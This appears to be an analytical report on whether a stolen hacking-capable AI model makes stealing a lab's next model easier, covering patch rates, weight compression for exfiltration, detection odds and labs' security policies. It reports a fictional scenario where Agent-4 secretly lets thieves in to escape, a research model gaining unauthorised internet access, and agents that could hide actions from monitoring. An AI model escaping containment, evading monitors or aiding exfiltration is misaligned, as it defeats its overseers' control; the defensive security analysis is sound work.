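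More searches won't reveal a flaw that n can never find. A thief who relies on n alone won't find it either, but a skilled thief would not do that. Human experts could direct the model, and extra training in hacking could make the stolen copy better than the original. Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta and then co-founded a security company, told ChinaTalk that if he were at the NSA, he would want to train a free model further for the operations he had in mind. A thief could do the same with a stolen model.

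The lab's next model gives it a margin against such improvements. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. A thief with Opus 4.6 would probably have found few of them before Mozilla fixed them all. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that an unreleased Claude model later found flaws in Chrome to which Google assigned 62 identifiers. Thirteen of them let an attacker break out of the browser's sandbox. Google has patched them, but finding so many serious flaws in such a heavily tested program suggests that earlier searches had missed a lot.

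The thief wants to steal n+1 itself, and when its weights first exist, the lab has only had n to search for flaws in its defences. The lab then needs weeks or months to search again with n+1 and fix what it finds. During that time, a thief with n faces defences that the lab has not yet used n+1 to improve.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a lab can fix security flaws in large numbers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The count isn't enough to tell how many were serious or how many remain, but a thief who had stolen a strong hacking model before the fixes would probably have had many flaws to find.

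### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. In April 2026 the company began giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure widely used software before others had similar models. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the figures came from 33 organisations, and that developers had so far released just over 9,300 patches. One patch can fix several flaws, but most of these flaws were probably still unfixed.

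Anthropic also scans free software itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to the findings.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before anyone has checked them | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, including some unreviewed | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

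Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, counting every severity. Earlier, in May, they had patched 75 of 530 serious ones, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most reports were still recent. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because they cover different severities, but repairs have clearly not caught up with reports.

Outsiders have criticised these figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details behind its May results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's headline count of fixes rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 noted in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting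 to Trickle In* (2026), so the list seems to be out of date. By either count, maintainers are fixing flaws far more slowly than Claude is finding them.

The delay comes mainly from human work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report, and design and test a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. False alarms add to the load. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities. A thief gets false alarms too, but can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. The thief can also stop looking after finding enough flaws that work, and doesn't have to persuade a volunteer to do anything.

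Companies can patch flaws faster in code they own. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes much of that speed to the customers owning the code. A lab has the same advantage with its own systems, but with a supplier's software it has to wait for the supplier to release a patch and then install it.

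A better model may not shorten that wait. Suppose new supplier code introduces five flaws a month that n can find. If each stays open for two months, about ten are open at any time. If suppliers fixed each flaw within two weeks, only two or three would be open. Searching the same code with n+1 therefore makes little difference to a thief with n unless suppliers also fix flaws faster.

Mathur reports that Anthropic is replacing third-party software with its own, which Claude helps to write, so that it can fix some flaws itself instead of waiting for others to fix them. But new code brings new flaws, and fewer outsiders check it if it is private.

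Slow reporting also leaves a lab with a list of unreported flaws that a thief could steal. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Claude's findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed. Some of the other 4,147 may be duplicates or flaws that maintainers already knew about. A thief who stole the rest could exploit those flaws without running a model to find them. Nevo's warning that attackers break into the channels people use to report flaws therefore applies to labs as well.

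### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A repair hurts the thief only if it closes a flaw that the thief has found or would have found. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often human searchers found the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of RAND, studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 publicly recorded flaws and found that 15 to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. At these rates, a thief with 20 flaws unknown to others would lose between one and four of them in a year.

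AI models should find the same flaws more often than people did, because they learn from similar data and can search far more code. When Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for fixing flaws in November 2026, it said it could no longer assume that others were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) quotes no rate, so the evidence on how much more often this happens with models is indirect.

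Garrity found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is about 9% of the 202 findings then marked as fixed, if that is the right comparison. According to VulnCheck, the security firm AISLE had found one of the 18 and supplied the fix. The true share of flaws that others had also found could be higher, because this count leaves out those found but not yet fixed, or lower, if some of the fixes were by-products of other changes.

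By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, which may repeat other people's reports or Anthropic's own. VulnCheck calculates this as 4.4% of all 37,966 candidates, but the label seems to apply only to the 7,349 findings in the public list, which would make the share 23%. Only two findings had the label in September, so the increase probably comes more from record-keeping than from a sudden rise in overlap.

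The overlap between two searchers' findings can be very high for simple flaws. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the same 93% of the planted flaws every time, so two people running it would have had nearly the same list. But a lab and its suppliers should fix simple flaws first, so the remaining flaws would tend to be ones that searchers find only occasionally. A high average overlap can therefore make the lab look safer than it is.

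### Twenty flaws

Suppose n can find 20 usable flaws in the software that a lab depends on, and the lab has a 95% chance of getting each one fixed before the thief uses it. If the chances are independent, at least one flaw remains in about 64% of cases:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the lab has a 99% chance of fixing each flaw, the figure is about 18%. To get it below 5%, the lab would need about a 99.75% chance of fixing each one.

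But the chances are unlikely to be equal or independent. The lab might be certain to fix the 16 flaws in its own code but have only a 75% chance of fixing each of the four in suppliers' software, which still averages 95%. If those four are all in one supplier's product and a single update would fix them, either all four get fixed or none do.

| How the lab fixes the 20 flaws | Average number fixed | Chance that at least one remains |
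|---|---|---|
| 95% chance for each, independent | 19 | 64% |
| 99% chance for each, independent | 19.8 | 18% |
| 16 certain, 75% chance for each of the other four, independent | 19 | 68% |
| 16 certain, 75% chance that one update fixes the other four | 19 | 25% |

A shared update makes a gap less likely, but when there is a gap, the thief has four flaws. A shared blind spot would have a similar effect, because if the lab's model tends to miss a certain kind of mistake, it may miss every example.

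One missed flaw is often not enough to get a thief all the way from a supplier to the weights. Suppose ten of the 20 flaws are in the supplier's systems, seven in the office network and three around the weights. With a 95% chance of repair for each, the chance that at least one remains at every stage is

(1 − 0.95¹⁰) × (1 − 0.95⁷) × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.14 ≈ 1.7%

The separate stages protect the lab much more than the 64% figure suggests, provided the thief needs a flaw for each of them.

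### Ways in that don't need a flaw

Saxe said that attackers gain at least a plurality of their first footholds in networks through social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving access. Neither n nor n+1 can patch an employee's judgement, so the thief in the last example might skip the first two stages by tricking an employee and getting straight into the office network. The thief would then need only one of the three flaws around the weights to remain, which raises the chance of a way through from 1.7% to 14%.

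A newer model can still help to catch an intruder who gets in this way, because the lab can detect intruders by their behaviour without knowing how they got in. Saxe pointed out that even the largest technology companies have only dozens or scores of people investigating suspicious activity on their networks, whereas AI could examine far more of it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

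Some defenses don't depend on the lab having a better model. Since April 2026 Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. A thief with one security flaw to exploit and one stolen password would still have to find an account with the right access and a way to get the weights out.

### Studying the lab's own model

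Labs also use their models in their defences. Anthropic uses Claude to review its own code and to look for weaknesses in the closed environments where it runs AI agents. The company also lets teams approve their own projects if Claude rates the security risk low enough.

A thief with the weights could study the model offline for as long as they liked, without the lab noticing. They might learn what kinds of flaw it tends to miss and what it wrongly treats as harmless. Customers can learn some of this from a hosted model, but they can't examine its internal calculations. If the lab's defences relied on the stolen model, its blind spots would be more useful to the thief than to an attacker without the weights. This risk is an inference, and no known attack has worked this way.

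A thief who stole the older model would not have the lab's whole defence, because much of it is outside the weights. Anthropic's tool for reviewing projects, for example, also draws on an internal index of company policies, past decisions and related systems. The lab can also move its defences to the newer model, although the two models may share some weaknesses if they were trained in similar ways. Human reviewers or another company's model would be a more independent check.

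### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argued that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, though they thought a coordinated effort could eventually shift the balance. They found that defenders were using AI to detect threats but were not yet widely using it to sort and repair flaws. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below human experts at exploiting flaws on the benchmarks they reviewed, so their finding predates models that can take over a simulated company network.

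Saxe argues that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. Software makers can run every available tool on their code before they release it, and he said defenders had fixed tens of thousands of flaws with AI. Attackers still mostly use social engineering and known flaws. His company sells security. He accepts that deploying AI for defence is slow.

Little of Saxe's evidence about attackers applies to a thief who has stolen model n, because most of the attackers he describes don't have a frontier model without safeguards. His point about checking code before release is more relevant, but these checks only help defenders whose model is about as good as the thief's. The lab always has such a model, but its suppliers may not, particularly if the lab has restricted access to n because n is so good at hacking.

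Giving suppliers early access would reduce that disadvantage, and Guo and colleagues recommended early access for defenders in general. Glasswing has given it to some organisations, but its results support Guo and colleagues' concern about repairs. By the lab's own count, maintainers of free software had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. If a lab's suppliers are that slow, a thief could still be using n to find ways into their systems months after the lab had used n+1 to clear its own code of flaws.

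## Is a lab that has been robbed once easier or harder to rob again?

A lab that discovers a theft might tighten its security fast enough to make a second theft less likely than the first, even if the thief now has a better hacking tool. For this reason, Banerjee says attackers might get only "one chance", which they might not want to use on a model that won't speed up their AI research. He doubts the argument himself, because "security is hard".

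A thief who expected only one chance would save it for the most valuable model. The lack of a known theft so far would then be less reassuring, because the most capable attackers might be waiting for a more valuable model.

### One theft and no second

The fullest account of how a lab might react comes from AI 2027, a fictional month-by-month scenario of AI progress published in April 2025. Dean wrote his *Security Forecast* as a supplement to it. In the scenario, Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of Agent-2, the newest model of an invented American lab called OpenBrain, in February 2027. An AI system monitoring the lab's network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the lab tells the White House. Military and intelligence staff then join the lab's security team, and their first priority is to prevent further thefts.

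OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres. It keeps the links between the data centres that train the next model, which have to send weights to one another quickly, and adds more monitoring and encryption to them. By May it has Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes. Stealing it in a similar way would take more than three months. A top-priority Chinese operation might still succeed, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would see the preparations.

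In AI 2027, some Chinese officials suggest in August trying harder to steal the weights again, perhaps by getting people into a data centre, but no second theft follows. China is only about two months behind by then, so weights that took three months to copy out might be no better than China's own models by the time they arrived. One of the scenario's writers later gave this as a reason for stopping at one theft, along with how quickly the lab could slow down another attempt, but called the choice "a toss up".

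China's lag is small, but other thieves may be further behind. In 2026 the best free models were about four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so a group that relied on free models could still gain from a three-month-old stolen model.

AI 2027 also doesn't really test whether one theft makes the next easier. China steals Agent-2, which is only slightly worse at hacking than the best people, but uses it mainly to speed up AI research and never for a second theft. The scenario therefore shows how a lab might improve its security after a theft, but not whether those improvements would stop an attacker who uses the stolen model.

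### How fast a lab can harden

Dean adapts RAND's security levels to the theft of weights and defines them more precisely. For example, a lab is at weights security level 3 if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an OC3-class operation (a criminal syndicate or an insider) that tries to steal its frontier weights in under two months. Because of the time limit, a lab can reach a higher level partly by slowing the copying. The definition does not cover a thief willing to take longer.

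In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's security is at level 3.3 at the end of 2026 and takes about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5. It had risen by only 1.1 levels in the two years before that, so it improves about three times as fast in the year of the theft. The theft isn't the only reason, because he expects the government to step in partly because the models have become so valuable, and it might have done so anyway. Only the improvement that the theft causes can push the theft multiplier below 1.

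Twelve months may also be too optimistic. Level 5 could take five years of research and development, according to a summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Dean reports a November 2024 workshop poll on whether the US government could bring an entire frontier project to level 5 in less than six months if it made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion. Of the 27 people who answered, 56% disagreed and 22% agreed.

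Even on the 12-month schedule, OpenBrain builds Agent-3 and Agent-4 before it reaches level 5 in December 2027. For most of that year, both models are exposed to the best-resourced attackers, and they are safe only if slower measures are good enough or China does not try to steal them.

The lab's government also has to find out about the theft and act. Dean polled ten participants at a security forecasting session in January 2025. On average they gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn within a month that a state had stolen frontier weights. They gave a 32.8% chance that it would intervene urgently, to reach level 5 within six months, if it learned that China had stolen a model able to solve every problem in Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Multiplying the two gives

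0.469 × 0.328 ≈ 15%

for a theft that the government discovers quickly and answers urgently. Dean raised the first figure for his scenario, in which the government is already watching the lab closely. Ten people's guesses are weak evidence, and they made them before AI agents had broken into real companies. But they do suggest that people who work on this problem don't take a strong reaction for granted.

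### Limits on outgoing data

OpenBrain's quickest protection is to limit how fast data can leave its data centres. The time a thief needs to get the file out is its size divided by the rate at which the data can leave. For 10 terabytes to take 90 days, the lab would have to hold the thief to

10,000,000 megabytes ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.3 megabytes per second

This is slower than many home internet connections. Dean's table allows 5 terabytes a month for a model of this size, which is enough to transfer the file out in two months.

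The delay matters because each day gives the lab another chance to notice. Brown and colleagues turn this into a simple formula. If the lab has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft on any given day, the chance that a transfer lasting *T* days finishes unnoticed is

(1 − p)ᵀ

If a lab has a 1% chance of detecting a theft each day, a 90-day transfer has about a 40% chance of success. If the daily chance of detection is 5%, the chance of success falls to 1%. At 0.1%, the daily chance that Brown and colleagues assume, the thief succeeds 91% of the time despite the limit on transfer speed. Slowing a thief down therefore achieves little unless someone is likely to notice the traffic.

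A lab that serves the public can't set the limit as low as it likes. For a model similar to GPT-4, Brown and colleagues assume about 100 million daily users, each receiving ten pages of text. That comes to about 3 terabytes a day, or 35 megabytes per second, which is 27 times the rate in the example. A thief could use only a small part of that traffic without standing out, but the lab has to let all of it through. Pictures and video add much more data. A user who also gets one picture a day receives about 50 times as much data as one who gets only text.

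Brown and colleagues suggest that a lab could store the language model's weights on separate machines from those that generate and send images or audio, so that the weights sit behind a slower connection. A slower connection is easier to impose on a model that the lab keeps to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3, because no customers are waiting for its answers.

The lab may have restricted outgoing traffic before the first theft. Anthropic's computing clusters, for example, now block outgoing traffic by default. If a thief stole the weights despite such a restriction, the lab would have fewer quick improvements left to make than OpenBrain has, and its security might improve much less.

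### Smaller files

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the model. Brown and colleagues studied how far this can go by compressing open-weight models much more than usual and then repairing the damage with further training. Developers who compress a model for everyday use need it to work well immediately, which limits them to about a fourfold reduction. A thief can repair the model later, on other computers, and so can accept far more damage at first.

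The best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. After roughly 16-fold compression and repair, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. The repair used one billion tokens, about 0.01% as many as the model's original training. When Brown and colleagues gave a model with random weights the same repair training, it scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file must still have contained the knowledge.

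At 16-fold compression, the 90-day transfer would take less than six days. The experiment started from 16-bit weights, so the saving is smaller if the lab already stores its weights in fewer bits. Dean's file sizes assume 8-bit weights, which would shrink only about eightfold, so the transfer would take about 11 days. The 8-terabyte file he forecasts for the end of 2026 would shrink to about 1 terabyte, rather than the 500 gigabytes that 16-fold compression would give.

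| Lab's daily chance of noticing | Thief's chance over 90 days (no compression) | Over 11 days (8-fold) | Over 5.6 days (16-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 40% | 89% | 95% |
| 5% | 1% | 56% | 75% |

Compression helps the thief most when the lab is good at detecting transfers. If the lab has a 5% chance of noticing the transfer each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from near zero to more than 50%.

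The results for larger models are less clear. Qwen2-7B, with seven billion weights, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test after compression to about 1.5 bits per weight, although it got only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues think bigger models may be easier to compress, because Llama 3 70B's weights stayed very close to the originals even at 160-fold compression, but they lacked the resources to fully test the compressed model. They also didn't test hacking. A model that still answers multiple-choice questions well might make too many small errors to complete an attack with dozens of steps, and a damaged copy of the newest model might be little more useful to a thief than an intact older one.

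The formula also leaves out some of the thief's difficulties. More activity might make detection more likely, and the lab might notice the computing needed to compress the weights on its own machines. But making models resistant to compression has not worked well so far. Brown and colleagues trained a model for this, and it became only 3 to 10% harder to compress.

Frontier models may also be smaller than the scenario assumes. Dean himself expected the file to shrink from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 by December. At 1.3 megabytes per second, a thief could extract a file the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) in two weeks without further compression.

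Someone who commented on AI 2027 before its release later argued that China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. The commenter had become less confident in limits on outgoing data as a defence because compression was improving and developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on the results. The commenter still thought a single theft was plausible, but less likely.

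If the next model is largely the old one with more training, a thief who already has the old weights may need to steal only the changes to them, which could take up less space than the whole new model. The first theft would then make the second easier even if the stolen model couldn't hack at all. Nobody seems to have measured how much space this would save between two real frontier models.

### A theft that nobody notices

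A lab that doesn't know about a theft won't improve its security in response. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another AI Futures Project scenario, explores this, starting with a similar theft of Agent-2. The White House again adds security staff, this time at three competing labs, but the labs are mostly concerned with keeping up with one another. In October 2027 Chinese hackers steal Agent-4 using an approach like the earlier one, and this second theft goes "entirely undetected".

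The hackers succeed because Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work, wants to escape and secretly lets them in. The second theft therefore depends on an insider, the model itself, and not on the hacking skills of the stolen Agent-2. AI Futures Project has now written one story with a single theft and another with two, so neither is evidence of how often a second theft would happen. In the later story, American intelligence notices that the Chinese lab's models have improved implausibly fast but doesn't learn why.

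After an unnoticed theft, an intruder who still has access could wait for the next model and repeat the same steps. The intruder might not want to use the stolen model against the lab, since a new attack could expose access that already works. In AI 2027, Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it started too late and hadn't infiltrated the right places.

A lab might also find the break-in but miss the copying, or find the copying but misunderstand how the thief got in. LastPass and Microsoft both had more data stolen after they knew about a first theft.

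Brown and colleagues hid a mark in a model's weights that can record when and where a particular copy was made. They could still read the mark after further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. If the mark survived, a lab could use it to find out which of its sites a stolen copy had leaked from. The lab couldn't read the mark in a copy that a state kept secret.

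The poll figures can show how much detection matters, if combined with some invented multipliers. Suppose an urgent response halves the chance of a later theft (*k* = 0.5), a slow response only cancels what the thief gained (*k* = 1), and an unnoticed theft doubles the chance (*k* = 2). The poll implies a chance of about 15% for the urgent response, 32% for the slow one and 53% for a theft that the government doesn't learn of within a month. Treating that last group as unnoticed, the average is

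0.15 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 1 + 0.53 × 2 ≈ 1.5

With these multipliers, the average would fall to 1 only if an urgent response were twice as likely as an unnoticed theft. The result exaggerates the risk if many thefts are discovered after a month or two, while there is still time to protect the next generation. It also assumes that the lab's government knows everything the lab knows.

### What a better hacker can get past

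If the lab does discover the theft and closes the thief's old way in, the stolen model matters more, because the thief needs a new way in. How much the model helps depends on what the lab has changed.

| What the lab changes | What a stolen hacking model can do about it |
|---|---|
| Fixes the flaws the thief used | Look for others, especially in suppliers' software |
| Replaces passwords and keys | Help to steal new ones |
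| Gives fewer employees access to the weights | Help to attack the accounts that remain, but not create more of them |
| Limits outgoing data with software | Possibly find a flaw in the software that enforces the limit |
| Replaces fast outside lines with slow ones | Help with compression, but not make the lines faster |
| Moves weights to machines with no outside connection | Very little, unless somebody can reach the machines |
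| Vets and watches its staff | Help to write convincing messages, but not replace a recruited insider |

These are judgements, since no published test has tried a model against a lab that had just strengthened its security. They suggest that if a lab only fixes flaws and changes passwords, the thief has to find new flaws and steal new passwords, which a hacking model does well. Slow network lines and isolated machines are harder to overcome, because exploiting a software flaw doesn't increase a cable's capacity.

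Such restrictions make people inside the lab more useful to the thief. Participants in Dean's poll gave a 51% chance that 200 top AI researchers in a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project had selected them to avoid this. In AI 2027, China has years to recruit such people before the theft, and a spy at OpenBrain is still passing research secrets to Beijing months afterwards. A criminal group with only the stolen model and no insider would probably be unable to rob such a lab.

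## What follows for protecting the first models with strong hacking skills?

A lab normally guards a model according to how much harm outsiders could do with it and how capable the likely thieves are. If stolen models help with further thefts, the thieves' present abilities understate the threat, because after the first theft one of them can also use the model. A lab should therefore plan its defences against attackers who already have the model it is protecting.

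A criminal syndicate with a stolen hacking model could look for flaws much faster than its own members can, but it would still lack a leading state's infrastructure and legal cover. A lab that needed SL3 to keep such a group out would then need stronger security, especially against software flaws, but probably not all of SL4.

To test whether its protection is strong enough, a lab can give an internal attack team an unrestricted copy of the model, a realistic budget and whatever an intruder would probably learn during a first theft, then see how close the team gets to the next model's weights. Anthropic has automated a similar test of a different defence, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, reports that the automated system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons. The system took one or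 two days, while the human attackers had weeks to months.

### Protection before release

A lab saves copies of the weights during training and often uses a model internally before selling it, so a thief can steal a model well before its release. Some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model, "Model 2", and said it had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A rule that required better security only at release would never apply to a model that stays internal, even though a thief gains most from stealing unreleased models.

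Even a rule based on test results can take effect too late. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached its Critical level for hacking. It then required its strictest security for all work involving the model and paused the work that fell short. Some work on Astra had evidently gone on under weaker security until then. Eleven days later, a significant number of the paused tasks had still not resumed, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

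The lab can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to base the protection on a forecast of the model's hacking skills. The forecast should leave a wide margin, since Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older. If the forecast is too high, the lab wastes money and some research time, but it can relax the controls once it has tested the model. If the forecast is too low and someone steals the weights, the lab can't get them back.

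### Which models count as early?

The argument for extra protection applies to any model that would be more useful than free or rented models for stealing the lab's next model. It is strongest for the first model with a particular skill, because nobody has yet searched the lab's suppliers for the flaws that a model with this skill can find.

| Model (2026) | Evidence of hacking skill | Does it count as early? |
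|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Completed none of 10 attacks on AISI's simulated company network | Probably not |
| Mythos Preview | First to complete that attack; found over ten times as many Firefox flaws as Opus 4.6 | Yes, at least against criminals and middle-ranking states |
| GLM-5.3 | Almost as good as Mythos at writing exploits, according to Anthropic | No, because anyone can download it |
| GPT-6 Astra | Found and exploited zero-days in hardened software | Yes, and perhaps against leading states too |

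By OpenAI's own ratings, the start would be slightly earlier. The level below Critical, called High, covers models that can write working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. A model that fully met that description would already help a thief get into a lab's suppliers. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026, but treating a model as High doesn't require finding that it meets the description. The best model in AISI's tests that month couldn't complete the simulated attack.

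Mythos Preview is therefore the best candidate for the first early model, so the first chance to protect one has passed, but labs still have later ones to protect. Each time a closed model moves well ahead of the free ones, stealing it would give the thief a new advantage. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking skills of any models it had released.

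### What the labs' own rules require

Most leading labs have published a policy that links a model's dangerous skills to the protection it needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds, none of them for hacking: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one for automated research. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with" SL4 at the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone.

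*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that the report had no chapter, rating or threshold for hacking. But the commentary calls hacking the biggest single cause of changes in the report, including changes to the appendix on weight security. Anthropic is evidently responding to the risk, but no rule sets in advance how much protection a given level of hacking skill requires.

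The policy treats the theft of weights as a way for outsiders to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't mention further theft from the lab. This omission matters most for insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the list of attackers that its current security standard, ASL-3, has to stop. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the few employees who could steal one make little difference. That reasoning doesn't apply to further theft from the lab, which needs only one employee and one buyer.

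Anthropic also gave up its earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful labs stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, considers it better to be honest about such limits than to leave promises in place that a company won't keep, but warns that other labs may use the change as an excuse. The argument about competitors is weaker for compounding theft than for most other risks, because much of the benefit of preventing a second theft goes to the lab itself, whose next model isn't stolen.

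OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for hacking, and OpenAI tightened security when Astra reached the Critical threshold during development. The measures included stronger protection and encryption of the weights, according to Techzine. OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until their environment met higher standards, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Of the three labs, OpenAI has come closest to protecting a model as soon as its weights exist. But its August announcement covers what its own models might attack and doesn't discuss the risk that a thief could use one stolen model to steal the next.

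OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company says it is introducing safeguards earlier in development. The rewrite would be a good opportunity to add repeat theft to the reasons for requiring a given level of security.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework appears to have required less security. IFP describes an earlier version in which a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties needed only SL2, which isn't meant to stop syndicates or insiders. That threshold concerns weapons, so it is only a rough guide to what Google would require for a model with strong hacking skills. If Google also required only SL2 for hacking, most state-sponsored groups could probably steal the first such model without help from AI.

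### OpenAI's offline training environment

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, it now trains and tests these models in offline environments with several layers of isolation. OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of these environments. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (programs that imitate a separate computer), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks.

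OpenAI said it fixed the flaws its agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

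OpenAI built these controls to keep models in, but they also make theft harder, because a thief who breaks into the training environment also needs a way to get the weights out. They help less against someone who logs in as an employee and uses a route the lab has approved. OpenAI addressed this separately, saying after the Hugging Face attack that it was further controlling access to model weights.

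The tests also found a flaw in Brotli, a free compression tool that much web software includes. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI reported the flaw. A thief with a good hacking model could look for suppliers' unreleased fixes like this one. A lab could look for them too, and build its own copy of the software from the fixed code.

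### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into specific requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier labs, and the first draft came out in March 2026. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

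The standard puts all training and internal use of the protected models on a network with no connection to the outside. This network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the machines that work directly with the weights. These machines run only a minimum of software, which the lab has tested and signed beforehand. Running less software also leaves fewer flaws for a thief's hacking model to find. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing line is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails, and anything too big for the line has to leave on encrypted disks.

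Physical security matters more once the network is closed. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding to block radio signals that could reveal what a computer is doing. Staff are assigned to five levels of trust, with more thorough vetting at each higher level. Only those at the highest level can enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they must work in pairs.

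The chip requirement is harder to meet. The standard calls for AI processors that keep the weights safe even from an intruder who controls the rest of the computer. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell processors still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that chipmakers don't usually promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a lab that asks for them only after training a dangerous model will have to wait. *AI Security Priorities* recommends research on hardware that would itself protect the weights.

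The Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, 16 months before the start of 2028 and 40 months before the end of 2029. A lab that produced a new generation every six months would build between two and six more by then. Even once preparations are complete, the Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so the switch could take a whole generation. If a lab waited until it had tested its next model to decide, that model would have weaker protection for most of its useful life.

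Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to automating its own research, which explains some of the gap. Each lab decides which models to protect under the standard, so it could include a model because of its hacking skills. But training that model across several data centres might become impossible, because each enclave is in one building and large transfers go by disk. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

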